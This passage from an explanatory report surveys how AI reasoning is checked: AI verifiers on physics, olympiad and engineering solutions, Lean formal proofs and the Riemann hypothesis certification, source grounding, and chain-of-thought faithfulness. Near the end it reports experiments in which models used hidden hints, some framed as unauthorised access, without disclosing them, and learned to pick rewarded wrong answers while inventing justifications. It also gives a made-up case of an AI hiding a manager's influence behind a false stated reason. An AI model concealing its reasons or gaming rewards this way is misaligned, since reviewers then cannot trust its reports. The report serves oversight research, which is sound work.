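|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.726 | 0.961 | 0.844 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.769 | 0.822 | 0.795 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.389 | 0.899 | 0.644 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.426 | 0.837 | 0.632 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.648 | 0.543 | 0.595 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.343 | 0.736 | 0.540 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.676 | 0.380 | 0.528 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.972 | 0.078 | 0.525 |

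The average balanced accuracy was 0.637. Kimi K3 ran with little thinking time to save money, so its row may understate its ability.

Average balanced accuracy rose to 0.796 when the verifiers received the correct answer, labelled as known to be correct, and a warning that a right answer doesn't guarantee sound reasoning. It rose only to 0.712 when they received the same answer as an unverified suggestion.

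Most of the gain in sensitivity came from comparing answers. On solutions with wrong answers, average sensitivity rose by 0.299, and even Qwen3-32B, which had been close to chance overall, flagged 96% of them. On the 24 solutions with a right answer but an error in the reasoning, average sensitivity changed by −0.083 (95% confidence interval −0.196 to +0.030), so there is no evidence of a gain.

A program can flag every solution whose answer differs from the reference without reading any of the steps. This catches 83 of the 107 flawed solutions and passes all 130 sound ones. Its balanced accuracy is 0.888, higher than the verifiers' average with the same information.

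Having the answer helped the verifiers detect errors much more than it helped them locate errors. They named the exact step in 37.9% of flawed solutions with the answer, up from 26.1% without it. They missed fewer errors, but the share of cases where they placed the error too late in the solution rose from 20.9% to 34.7%. This may be because they worked backwards from the wrong answer, but the study doesn't establish that.

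Some of these failures reflect uncertainty about the labels. In the pilot, pairs of human annotators agreed on the step only 64.3% of the time, even when neighbouring steps counted as a match. In the main study, the physicists' labels and a separate set from two AI models marked the same step in 51.4% of the cases where both marked one. The verifiers did better on 19 solutions where both sets and the final label agreed on the step, but they still found it only 38.2% of the time without the answer and 63.2% with it.

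### What a wrong reference answer does

The reference answer can also be wrong, as some of the exam's official answers were. To measure the effect of a wrong reference answer, Yeadon and colleagues took 82 solutions with wrong answers and told seven of the verifiers that the wrong answer in each was certified as correct. The share of solutions flagged was 65.9 percentage points lower than when the verifiers checked the same solutions with the true reference answer, and 38.9 points lower than when they had no reference answer.

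The false answer even led verifiers to drop errors they had already found. In 177 cases, a verifier had named the exact faulty step when working without an answer. It passed the solution in two of these cases when given the true answer and in 98 when given the false one. Strong verifiers were also affected. Claude Fable 5 flagged 83% of these solutions without an answer and 19% with the false one.

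The verifier also made the opposite mistake, flagging errors in sound solutions. When the researchers paired 50 sound solutions with a wrong answer labelled as correct, the share flagged rose by 58 percentage points. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, the verifier placed the supposed error in a step before the conclusion. A reviewer reading such a report would see a criticism of a specific step, with no sign that it came from a faulty answer key.

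A verifier can reasonably trust a certified answer if the certificate is reliable, but its verdict then no longer gives a reviewer independent evidence about the argument. Having the verifier commit to a verdict before it sees the answer only partly solves this. When the verifiers in the study did so and could then revise their verdicts, they named the exact faulty step in 41.8% of flawed solutions, the best result of any condition. But they also withdrew some correct flags on solutions that reached the right answer.

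The finding about right answers rests on only 24 solutions, and the lead author settled the label for 16 of them. The people and models who set the labels knew the reference answer, so they may themselves have overlooked subtle errors in solutions with right answers. The experiment with false answers is more reliable because it compares verdicts on identical solutions. It also depends mainly on whether the final answer is wrong, and the two sets of labels agreed on that 95.6% of the time. All the errors were ordinary physics mistakes, and none was designed to escape a verifier.

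### Olympiad proofs

Many questions people ask an AI have no short answer to check. Pandit and colleagues built Hard2Verify for such cases, using 80 recent olympiad problems, most of which ask for a proof. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 200 solutions, and mathematicians spent more than 500 hours grading the 1,860 steps. They marked 780 steps as incorrect, including steps that built on an earlier error.

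The researchers tested 29 verifiers on three tasks: judging each step, judging the whole solution, and naming the first error. The table gives balanced accuracy for six of the verifiers. In the last task, a verifier succeeds on a flawed solution only if it names the step where the first error occurs.

| Verifier | Each step | Whole solution | First error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.865 | 0.897 | 0.706 |
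| gpt-oss-120B | 0.781 | 0.839 | 0.640 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.834 | 0.857 | 0.525 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.706 | 0.782 | 0.535 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.543 | 0.570 | 0.494 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 0.558 | 0.668 | 0.418 |

Weak verifiers failed mainly by passing almost everything. Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.494, but its harmonic mean for the same task was 0.025. Together, the two figures imply that it passed about 98% of sound solutions and identified the first error in about 1% of flawed ones. The same model had scored 58% on ProcessBench, so a good result on easier material is weak evidence that a model can check harder proofs.

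Letting a verifier reason for longer helped more than asking it repeatedly. With more reasoning, gpt-oss-120B's harmonic mean for judging steps rose from 0.615 to 0.746. A majority vote over up to 16 quick judgements by the smaller gpt-oss-20B made no meaningful difference. Using a different model as the verifier did not guarantee better checking either. Gemini 2.5 Pro found the fewest errors in its own solutions, but GPT-5 also found Gemini's errors the hardest to catch.

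Kohli and colleagues tested newer models on 100 of these solutions, with 916 steps in total, and on 305 statements from AI recommendations for 40 real cases in children's urology. Two physicians had labelled the statements.

| Verifier | Maths: sensitivity | Maths: specificity | Medicine: sensitivity | Medicine: specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.857 | 0.563 | 0.434 | 0.819 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.700 | 0.748 | 0.283 | 0.931 |
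| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.456 | 0.972 | 0.407 | 0.900 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.222 | 0.989 | 0.152 | 0.975 |

On the mathematics, GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 have almost the same balanced accuracy, between 0.71 and 0.72, but they make different mistakes. GPT-5.4-mini catches most flawed steps but rejects many sound ones, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely rejects a sound step but misses more than half of the flawed ones. DeepSeek-V4-Flash seems to make both kinds of mistake at similar rates, but it would still be hard to use on whole proofs. If it passes 74.8% of sound steps and its false alarms are independent, it will pass only about 7% of sound nine-step solutions.

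In medicine, the four models flagged only 15% to 43% of the problematic statements. The physicians' labels partly explain this, because the researchers counted hedged and partly true statements as problematic along with false ones. An AI judge with a looser standard would pass many of the hedged and partly true ones. Still, verifiers that miss this many problems would be little help to a reviewer deciding which statements to recheck. The table covers only small and mid-sized models, none of them its developer's strongest, so larger ones may do better.

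### Errors behind right answers in engineering

*EngTrace* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025) examined what verifiers find when the answer is right, a question the physics study could address with only 24 solutions. The test generates engineering problems from 150 templates, each of which also produces a full worked solution, so the correct value of every intermediate quantity is known. Fifteen engineers labelled the steps of 300 solutions by five models, with three engineers reading each solution.

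The engineers marked 178 incorrect steps in solutions with right answers, and 175 of them were calculation slips. An AI judge then checked the steps using the worked solution. Across all solutions, 64% of its flags were correct, but in solutions with right answers, only 7 of 15 were. With so few flags, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a fifth to nearly three quarters. An automatic check that recalculates the displayed arithmetic was more precise. On a separate sample of answers, an engineer confirmed 171 of its 189 flags. Together, the judge and the arithmetic check found only 36% of the incorrect steps in solutions with right answers.

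The engineers had found too few conceptual errors behind right answers to test the AI judges, so the researchers planted 60. Each was a misstated rule, formula or criterion, such as the wrong condition for turbulent flow, that left every number in the solution unchanged. Four AI judges caught at most about a third of these errors, and no automatic check caught any.

Trained reward models were also unreliable here. The best of the three tested was fairly good at ranking flawed steps below sound ones, but three out of four steps it flagged in solutions with correct answers were actually sound.

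### Verifiers that are too strict or too lenient

Zhou and colleagues call a verifier's general tendency to accept or reject its *strictness*. A lenient verifier repeats a faulty calculation instead of redoing it, as Qwen3-8B did with the *x* + 44 above. An overly strict verifier marks a matter of style as an error. For example, the same model rejected the correct area of a 4-by-5-yard rectangle over which side was the length.

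A lenient judge has often filled in something the argument leaves out. In an example from *LogicGraph* (2026), a solution concludes that a facility is "controlled" because it is operational and has dispensers. The problem includes a rule that would justify this, but the step doesn't cite it. A formal checker rejected the step, while the AI judges accepted it. Whether the judges were wrong depends on how strict the check needs to be. Someone checking a business analysis might accept an obvious premise left unstated, but someone marking a proof might not.

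The wording of a step can also make a false acceptance more likely. In *C2-Faith* (2026), OpenAI's o4-mini judged steps that researchers had altered. It wrongly accepted more of the steps written in procedural language, such as "let", "cancel" and "substitute", than of those with concrete fractions, roots or sums. When it was wrong, its explanation tended to affirm that the step "directly follows". A reviewer can treat such a phrase as a warning, since it gives a verdict without evidence that the verifier did the calculation.

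Some systems add a separate check for overly strict rejections. *Theoria* (2026) sends each type of step to a different judge, so that one redoes calculations and another checks that cited results exist and apply. The judges are told to look for errors, and a filter then reviews each rejection and cancels it only if every objection is a quibble. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026), leniency was the more common problem. The researchers inspected 17 proofs on which their verifier disagreed with GPT-5.4. The verifier was wrong on 13, and in 10 of those it had accepted a proof with an important step missing.

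A stricter verifier isn't necessarily better at telling sound steps from flawed ones. Zhou and colleagues changed Qwen3-8B's strictness by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activations just before it wrote about each step. Making it stricter on every solution caught more errors but rejected more sound work, and making it more lenient did the reverse. To improve on both, they had a small classifier first estimate whether each solution was sound, then made the verifier more lenient on solutions judged sound and stricter on the rest. On Hard2Verify, this scored 2.2 points higher than a vote over several runs and used about a seventh of the computing.

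The choice of score can hide this trade-off. Kohli and colleagues propose that a model only judge whether earlier statements support a later one, and that a program then trace each statement's support back to the facts of the case. With gpt-oss-120B on the medical cases, this raised the harmonic mean from 0.340 to 0.577, but balanced accuracy was about 0.58 with or without the method. The method flagged many more of the problematic statements but also rejected nearly half of the good ones. That may be worthwhile where a missed error is dangerous and a physician has time to review the flags.

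### Where an error starts and where it shows

A verifier that reads forward and stops at the first step it rejects may stop past the actual error, because a wrong assumption can look reasonable where it appears and cause a visible contradiction several steps later. In the November returns example, counting units looks fine at step 3. An analyst might notice the problem only if a later step compared the 5 with the number of products the company sells, which is four.

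Wang, Yang and colleagues designed a procedure for tracing such errors to their origin. For each step, a model judges whether the earlier steps support it and whether it supports the next step. Where the answers conflict, the model breaks that part of the trace into smaller pieces and checks it again. It then lists up to five steps where the error might have started, rewrites each one and tests whether the change removes the inconsistency. Finally, it chooses the most likely origin.

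On 400 solutions to school mathematics problems from ProcessBench, Qwen2.5-72B found the first error in 76.8% of flawed solutions with this procedure, up from 65.7% when it checked the whole solution at once. It accepted fewer of the error-free solutions, 90.7% instead of 93.3%. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the share of first errors found did not change, but the share of error-free solutions accepted rose from 79.3% to 95.3%.

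The procedure's advantage should grow with the distance between an error and its consequences, and results on an artificial arithmetic task support this. On the shortest problems, the procedure scored 98.4%, slightly below the 99.4% of a method that only checks forward. On the longest, the procedure scored 56.5% and the forward-only method scored 46.6%.

On medical reasoning with planted errors, part of the improvement came from the model being stricter. With the procedure, Qwen2.5-32B located 40.0% of the errors, up from 17.8%, but it passed only 71.1% of the sound traces, down from 98.7%. A reviewer would have had to investigate false alarms in more than a quarter of the sound cases.

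## Which reasoning can be checked by software or against its sources?

AI verifiers that read ordinary prose miss many errors and reject some sound steps. Software can do better when the steps have an exact meaning, as in a formal proof, where it can check every inference. It can also repeat every calculation in a data analysis, although it can't tell whether the calculation answers the question. A reader still has to check claims that rest on documents, but can compare one small claim with one passage instead of judging a whole argument.

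### How Lean checks a proof

Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one in which every step has been checked against the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. There are too many steps to check by hand, so mathematicians use programs called proof assistants. The most popular is Lean, whose shared library, Mathlib, contains nearly 300,000 theorems that new proofs can cite.

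The proof checker Lean can verify a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even. Formally, a number is even if it is twice some whole number. Given *a* = 2*k* and *b* = 2*m*, the proof has to supply a whole number *n* with *a* + *b* = 2*n*. It uses *n* = *k* + *m* and cites the distributive law, which gives 2*k* + 2*m* = 2(*k* + *m*). Lean confirms that the law is in the library and applies to these terms, and that the result matches the claim. If the proof used *n* = *k* × *m* instead, Lean would reject it. Lean accepts a step only if a rule allows it, so a phrase such as "this clearly follows" has no effect.

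In Lean, a small component called the *kernel* decides whether to accept each proof, as Breitner explains in *Riemann con leche* (2026). The rest of Lean, including the tools that search for proofs automatically, only proposes steps. If the kernel works correctly, a mistake by those tools or by an AI that writes the proof can't get a false theorem accepted, so someone checking the proof doesn't need to trust the AI.

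### What people still have to check

Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the statement someone intended. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem states that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* has no solution in positive whole numbers when *n* is 3 or more. Buzzard writes a Lean version that looks right but is false, because it refers to natural numbers, which in Lean include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Any attempt to prove it would fail. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous, because Lean would accept the proof.

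Reading the statement can be a large job, since its meaning depends on every definition it uses. The AI company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 5,600 lines of AI-generated code define the groups on the list, and Buzzard had not met anyone who had checked the hardest of these definitions. Buzzard writes that the best evidence that the definitions are right is that Axiom's code proves the theorem. If a definition described the wrong group, the list would probably be incomplete and the theorem false. But this reasoning doesn't rule out errors that leave the theorem true, such as a definition that is too broad, which would produce a weaker theorem that Lean would still accept.

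The formal statement may also differ from the one in the accompanying paper. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-generated mathematics papers. Buzzard counts 290 results with Lean code, and for about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with verified code could easily have assumed that it did.

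Finally, someone has to check the axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof. An author could declare the desired theorem as an axiom and then "prove" it in one line, or use Lean's placeholder "sorry" in place of a missing proof. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, describes a command that exposes both by listing every axiom a theorem depends on. A normal proof uses at most three, all standard in Lean's logic. The manual also recommends treating unreviewed AI-generated proofs as possibly malicious. For these proofs, a person writes the intended statement in a separate file, and a tool called comparator checks that the submitted code proves exactly that statement.

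### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that every zero of the zeta function has real part ½, apart from those at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The zeta function encodes the distribution of the prime numbers. The proof had about 17 million lines in 175,187 Lean files, far more than anyone could read.

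The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. The certificate answers four questions Buzzard had posted the week before.

| Question | Evidence for the Riemann proof |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement match the hypothesis? | The statement is part of Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory have vetted it |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof |
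| Does the code prove that statement? | Two tools compared its theorem with a separate file that states the hypothesis and imports only Mathlib |
| Is the proof valid? | Lean's kernel and several independent checkers accepted the exported proof |

The Lean statement of the Riemann Hypothesis was easier to trust than most because Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had published it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* sixteen months earlier, so nobody could have tailored it to the proof. An altered copy of Mathlib could still have changed what the statement meant. Sutherland (2026) ruled this out in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* by confirming that all 8,322 Mathlib files matched the official ones byte for byte.

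People use several checkers because one alone can accept an invalid proof. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an invalid AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about a simple rule for generating sequences of numbers, and Lean accepted it. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) traces the error to a check missing from Lean's kernel. A one-week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker, also accepted the proof because of an unrelated bug. Lean's developers fixed the kernel within an hour of receiving a reduced example, but the case shows that two independent checkers can fail on the same proof.

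Lean's developers then added con-leche, a formally verified checker. According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), Claude wrote con-leche and proved, under human supervision, that it accepts only proofs that are consistent relative to set theory. This rules out programming mistakes in the checker, but not in the compiler that turns its code into a running program. To guard against compiler bugs, there is a second version, con-ron, written in another programming language. Both checkers accepted the Riemann proof.

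On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version of the proof that is about 76,000 lines long, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. It proves the same five theorems, including the generalized Riemann hypothesis for a wider family of functions. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that six checkers accepted it after a five-hour run. The original proof was enough to establish the result, but the shorter one is easier to recheck and leaves much less to read for people who want to study the argument.

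### What a certificate leaves open

The certificate shows that the theorem is true and that the Lean argument for it is sound, but it does not explain the proof. Torres reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026) that Alpöge released no conventional paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Rubinstein, working with three AI systems, has drafted a 265-page guide for human readers. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from thirteen other hypotheses, none of which it proves outright, so a reader can follow the last part of the argument but has to rely on Lean for the rest. Relying on Lean is enough for someone who wants to use the Riemann hypothesis as a premise, but not for someone who wants to adapt the method to another problem.

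Checking a proof in Lean does not verify a written proof of the same theorem. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) distinguishes finding some Lean proof of a theorem from accurately translating a particular written proof. An AI translating a flawed argument can replace the flawed part with something that works, and Lean cannot detect the substitution. The paper shows that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, does not correspond to the company's written proof. Lean's check still establishes the theorem, but mathematicians who study the written proof are reading an argument that Lean did not check.

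Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose. This worst-case result doesn't measure how often translations go wrong in practice.

The mathematician Benjamin Friedman raises a different objection in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He believes results that have passed Lean's checks, but regards this as basically an appeal to authority, because he thinks a sceptic knows a theorem is true only after studying the proof and being convinced by it. Most people who accept the Riemann proof are relying on others, but Rubinstein and others have published their scripts, so anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the checks, which is unusual for an appeal to authority. A 940-page draft of a human-written proof of the same hypothesis appeared on the day of Alpöge's announcement. Readers using AI models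 reported problems with it within hours, but mathematicians had no comparable way to settle whether it was right.

### Pseudo-formalization

Formal proofs used to take years to write. The one for the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human labour. By September 2026, Anthropic's AI could write a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. But many areas of research lack the definitions Lean would need, and many readers want to know whether a proof written in ordinary prose is right as it stands.

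Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, propose a middle course in which a language model rewrites the proof as short modules in ordinary language. Each module states its premises, its conclusion and the argument that connects them, and names the other modules it uses. No module may depend on itself through others, which rules out circular arguments. The model then checks each module separately, assuming the modules it relies on are correct, and combines the reported errors into a verdict. Users can choose to have it ignore typos and other trivial objections.

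Rewriting a proof so that each lemma lists its premises makes it easier to see when the proof uses a stronger result than the one it established. One solution to an olympiad problem shows that a set *S* cannot contain both a number *d* and its negative, −*d*. A later lemma treats this as if it meant that all the nonzero numbers in *S* have the same sign, which is a stronger claim, since the set {1, −2} satisfies only the first. The two claims are far apart in the original proof, but the rewritten version lists the weaker one among the lemma's premises, and the model flagged the mismatch.

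The researchers tested the method on 16 AI-written proofs of research problems, in which expert referees had identified 24 errors. One run found 66% of the errors, compared with 54% when the same model, GPT-5.5, read the original proofs directly, a difference of about three errors. The share of reported errors that were real was nearly the same, at 77% with the method and 76% without it. On 100 mathematics papers whose authors had later corrected a mistake, a smaller model missed roughly 40% of the known errors after eight runs, whether it used the method or read the papers directly.

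The method improves a model's reading of a proof but doesn't guarantee that the reading is correct. Rewriting the proof can also repair or distort it, as translating it into Lean can. In an optional step, also done by a language model, the new version is compared with the original and any differences are corrected.

### Rerunning a data analysis

For an analysis done in code, the nearest equivalent to a proof checker is running the code again on the same data. This confirms that the code produced the reported numbers, and that they weren't mistyped, taken from a different file or made up by the model. Reading the intermediate tables as well can expose other mistakes through their row counts. For example, if an assistant combines 300 orders with a list of parcels, the result might have 345 rows. The code gives no error because combining the tables is a valid operation, but some orders probably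 came in two parcels, and any later count of the rows will include those orders twice.

Rerunning code cannot show whether it computed the right thing. In the November example, the program would have returned 5 every time. A Lean statement can also fail to match the intended question, but mathematicians usually write down what they want to prove before they prove it. An analyst's request, by contrast, is often a single sentence, and the AI decides much of what it means while writing the code.

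One way to find these hidden choices is to repeat the analysis with other reasonable choices and see whether the conclusion changes. In a made-up example, a company asks an AI whether new packaging has reduced returns. Customers returned 40 of the 400 orders sent in the old packaging, and so far they have returned 24 of the 300 sent in the new packaging. The AI reports that the return rate fell from 10% to 8%.

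The code is correct, but the analysis involves at least two choices about which orders to count. In each group, it includes 20 cancelled orders that the company never shipped. It also includes 60 recent orders in the new packaging that customers can still return, though none has come back so far.

| Orders counted | Old packaging | New packaging |
|---|---|---|
| All orders | 10.0% | 8.0% |
| Without cancelled orders | 10.5% | 8.6% |
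| Without orders that customers can still return | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Without either | 10.5% | 10.9% |

Leaving out cancelled orders makes little difference, but leaving out the recent orders removes the improvement, so a reviewer can concentrate on the choice about recent orders.

Two of the four results are poor evidence because they include orders that customers can still return, which make the new packaging look better than it is. Agreement from similar analyses would not fix this. Someone who knows the business has to judge which analysis choices are defensible. If several defensible choices gave different answers, the data would not be enough to settle the question.

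A reviewer also needs a log of all the runs, including the ones the AI abandoned. If an AI runs twenty versions of an analysis and reports only the most striking one, the code for that version can still rerun perfectly, so rerunning it won't reveal the selection. The reviewer needs the random seeds too, the starting values that fix a program's random choices, because without them a rerun can differ from the original by chance.

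AI systems that carry out research are often released without the records needed to reproduce a run. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 such systems, most of them for research on AI itself, and found that 83% had public code but only 38% had released the necessary seeds or execution logs. Without these, an outsider could rerun public code but might not be able to tell whether a different result was due to an error or to chance.

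### Checking claims against their sources

To check a claim that rests on a document, the checker determines whether the document supports it. The report calls this support *grounding*. A long sentence can be partly grounded, so the checker first splits it into claims small enough to be either fully supported or not.

Kwon, Yoon and Hwang (2026), in *SAFE*, do this while a model is still working on its answer. Their questions require facts from several passages, such as the country in which a film's director was born. The model has to write each step as two things and the relation between them, for example:

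- *Night Harbour* – director – Ana Ruiz
- Ana Ruiz – born in – Lyon
- Lyon – located in – France

A second model, trained to check reasoning, compares each step with the source passages before the first model continues. Suppose the first model is working out which country Ruiz was born in, and one step states that Ruiz was born in Lyon. If no passage mentions Lyon, the step has no source. If the passages mention only that Ruiz studied in Lyon, both names are in the source but the relation is wrong. In either case, the second model outputs an explanation of the problem, and the first model retries the step before using the birthplace to infer the country.

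On 3,000 questions, this raised accuracy by an average of 8.8 percentage points over the strongest comparison method. When the models checked their own steps instead, accuracy fell from 76.7% to 75.2%. One of the five, Qwen2.5-14B, dropped from 80.7% to 75.1%. Ding and colleagues describe a similar weakness in ChemCrow, an AI chemistry assistant. Its developers found that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct results from flawed ones when it evaluated its own work.

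The conditions favoured the method. Every question came with ten passages that included the necessary evidence, and the researchers had removed questions for which their program could not trace a path from the passages to the answer (3% to 14%, depending on the dataset). Someone checking a research report may have to search a long document for the relevant passage, which may not exist. The 8.8 points also measure correct answers, not how many reasoning steps the passages support.

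A right answer does not show that the reasoning behind it is sound. In *GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026), people labeled 2,044 steps in 437 reasoning traces from ten models. Some tasks required the models to combine facts from Wikipedia passages, and others were logic questions from exams. Of the traces with at least one flawed step, 49.5% still reached the right answer. The flaws included bad inferences as well as unsupported facts. On the Wikipedia tasks, where nearly all the errors involved evidence, the figure was 51.6%, so checking only the answers would have passed about half of the traces in which a model misused a source.

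These traces included explicit citations, as the researchers had requested, but the annotators still rejected 44% of the steps on one set of Wikipedia questions and 49% on the other. These rates are too high to apply to AI answers in general, because Pham and colleagues chose traces on which three AI judges had disagreed, where automatic source checks are least certain. In the full collection of 160,000 traces, the judges agreed unanimously on 79.2% of the steps. People could still judge the selected traces fairly consistently, with an agreement score of 0.82, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce.

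Comparing a step with its cited passage works well for catching invented facts, contradictions and details attached to the wrong person, but less well for catching omissions. One category of error in GRACE is a step that declares information missing when it is in the documents. Such a step may cite nothing, so a checker has to search all the documents to refute it. A report that cites one favourable study and ignores three unfavourable ones requires the same kind of search, because each of its citations could pass the comparison.

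The packaging example shows how a business claim could be checked against its source. Suppose an AI's report cites the company's analysis for the sentence "New packaging cut returns by a fifth." A checker can split this into three claims: the return rate used to be 10%, it is now 8%, and the packaging caused the fall. The analysis contains both figures but no evidence about the cause, so the third claim fails. The 8% figure is misleading, but it passes because it matches the source. Someone has to go back to the orders to find that error.

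## Is the written reasoning what produced the answer?

The written reasoning is not always what produced the answer, because a model can write a sound argument for an answer it reached another way. In a 2025 experiment by the AI company Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet used hints hidden in exam questions but mentioned them in only 25% of its reasoning traces. Traces reveal more when a task is too hard for the model to do without writing out the steps.

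### When the argument is not the model's reason

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from 2024, adds 36 and 59 to get 95. When a user asks how, it describes the standard school method: 6 + 9 is 15, so write 5 and carry 1, and then 3 + 5 + 1 is 9. This is a sound argument for 95. But in March 2025, Anthropic researchers traced the model's internal computation and found a different method. One part of the network estimated the rough size of the sum, another calculated that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 must end in 5, and the model combined the two results to get 95.

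Someone who only wants the sum can ignore the mismatch, because the school method is easy to check in full, but it matters to someone who uses the explanation to predict how the model will do on later sums. Carrying works for numbers of any length, while combining an estimate with a last digit works only if the estimate is within about five of the true sum, and getting that close is harder with long numbers. A reader who believed the explanation could therefore trust the model too much when it adds long numbers.

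Whether the written reasoning produced the answer also matters when a reader can check only part of an argument. Suppose the manager who ordered the new packaging asks an AI to evaluate it and adds, "I'm fairly sure it's working." The AI includes recent orders that customers can still return, reports that returns fell from 10% to 8%, and explains that it wanted the largest possible sample. A reviewer would consider whether sample size is a good reason to include those orders. If the AI included them because of the manager's remark, the reviewer would find nothing in the trace to prompt an investigation of the remark's influence.

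Many researchers assume that a chain of thought shows how a model works. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought treated them as a way to interpret the model. Among the medical papers, 16 of 42 did.

### Planting a hint

To find out whether the remark influenced the AI, the company could run the analysis many times with the remark in the prompt and many times without it. With made-up numbers, the results might look like this:

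| | With the remark | Without the remark |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 100 | 100 |
| Runs that report an improvement | 75 | 30 |
| Of these, runs whose trace mentions the remark | 15 | – |

The remark added 45 favourable reports, so if it never pushed the AI the other way, about 45 of the 75 would not have occurred without it. It appears in only 15 traces, so it is missing from at least 30 of those 45. The disclosure rate is therefore more fairly put at no more than 15 out of 45, or a third. Dividing by all 75 would give 20%, which is too low because 30 of those runs would probably have been favourable anyway.

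The comparison shows that the remark had an effect, but not which runs it affected. Researchers can better identify individual affected answers by asking a model the same question with and without a hint, then looking only at the cases where it switches to the hinted answer.

Turpin and colleagues popularised such tests in 2023. They built sets of similar questions that differed in one biasing feature, as *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains. The feature changed the models' answers, but the traces did not mention it.

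In an experiment published in April 2025, Anthropic applied the idea to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. The researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions, some pointing to the right option and some to a wrong one. They attributed the answer to a Stanford professor in one hint, put it in fake metadata in another, and in a third told the model that it had gained unauthorised access to the answer. After confirming that a model had used a hint, they checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint.

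| Share of traces that mention the hint | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| All hints | 25% | 39% |
| Hints involving unauthorised access | 41% | 19% |

The traces that left out the hint were, on average, substantially longer than those that mentioned it, so length would have misled a reviewer who took it as a sign of openness.

In another experiment, the researchers trained models on questions where choosing a hinted wrong answer earned a reward. The models learned to choose it more than 99% of the time, but in most of the test settings they mentioned the hint in under 2% of traces. Often they invented a justification instead. In Anthropic's example, the question is which of four things raises the risk of cancer, and the hint points to fish. The model argues at length for fish in its trace, then abruptly drops the correct answer. A reviewer with medical knowledge could reject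 that argument without knowing about the hint. Anyone can also look for an abrupt change of answer with no new evidence, which is a warning sign.

### What the hint experiments leave unsettled

A trace that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than false. A doctor might write that an X-ray shows a fracture without mentioning that a nurse pointed it out, and the fracture would still be a good reason for the diagnosis. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) finds that incompleteness explains part of the apparent unfaithfulness in these tests. This defence is strongest when the stated reasons are enough to support the answer. It does not help the reviewer of the packaging report, because the omitted influence may explain a questionable choice.

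Correct hints also make the results hard to interpret. Suppose a model answers a question wrongly, then gets it right when a hint points to the correct option. The hint may have caused the change, or the model may have solved the problem on its second attempt. If the model solved it without using the hint, a trace that doesn't mention the hint is accurate, but the test may count it as unfaithful.

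Claude models released since the experiment still follow wrong hints, though less often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did. When Claude, GPT and Gemini models follow a hint, they mention it more often if it is wrong than if it is right. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models follow wrong hints relatively often and rarely mention them.

Comparisons with the 2025 figures are rough, though. For the newest Claude, GPT and Gemini models, outsiders can see only a summary of the chain of thought, so the full version may mention a hint that the summary omits. The measured rate also depends on which model judges the traces. Claude Opus 4.8 found many more mentions of hints in DeepSeek-R1's traces than the older Claude 3 Opus did in the same traces.

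### Changing the trace

Hint experiments change the question, but researchers can also leave the question alone and change the trace. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes three ways Lanham and colleagues did this with Claude models in 2023: cutting the trace short, rewording it and inserting a mistake.

In the November returns trace, for example, the third step adds the quantities, 2 + 3 = 5, and the fourth gives the answer, 5.

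- **Cut it short.** The researcher deletes everything after the second step and makes the model answer at once. If it still answers 5, it did not need to write out the addition.
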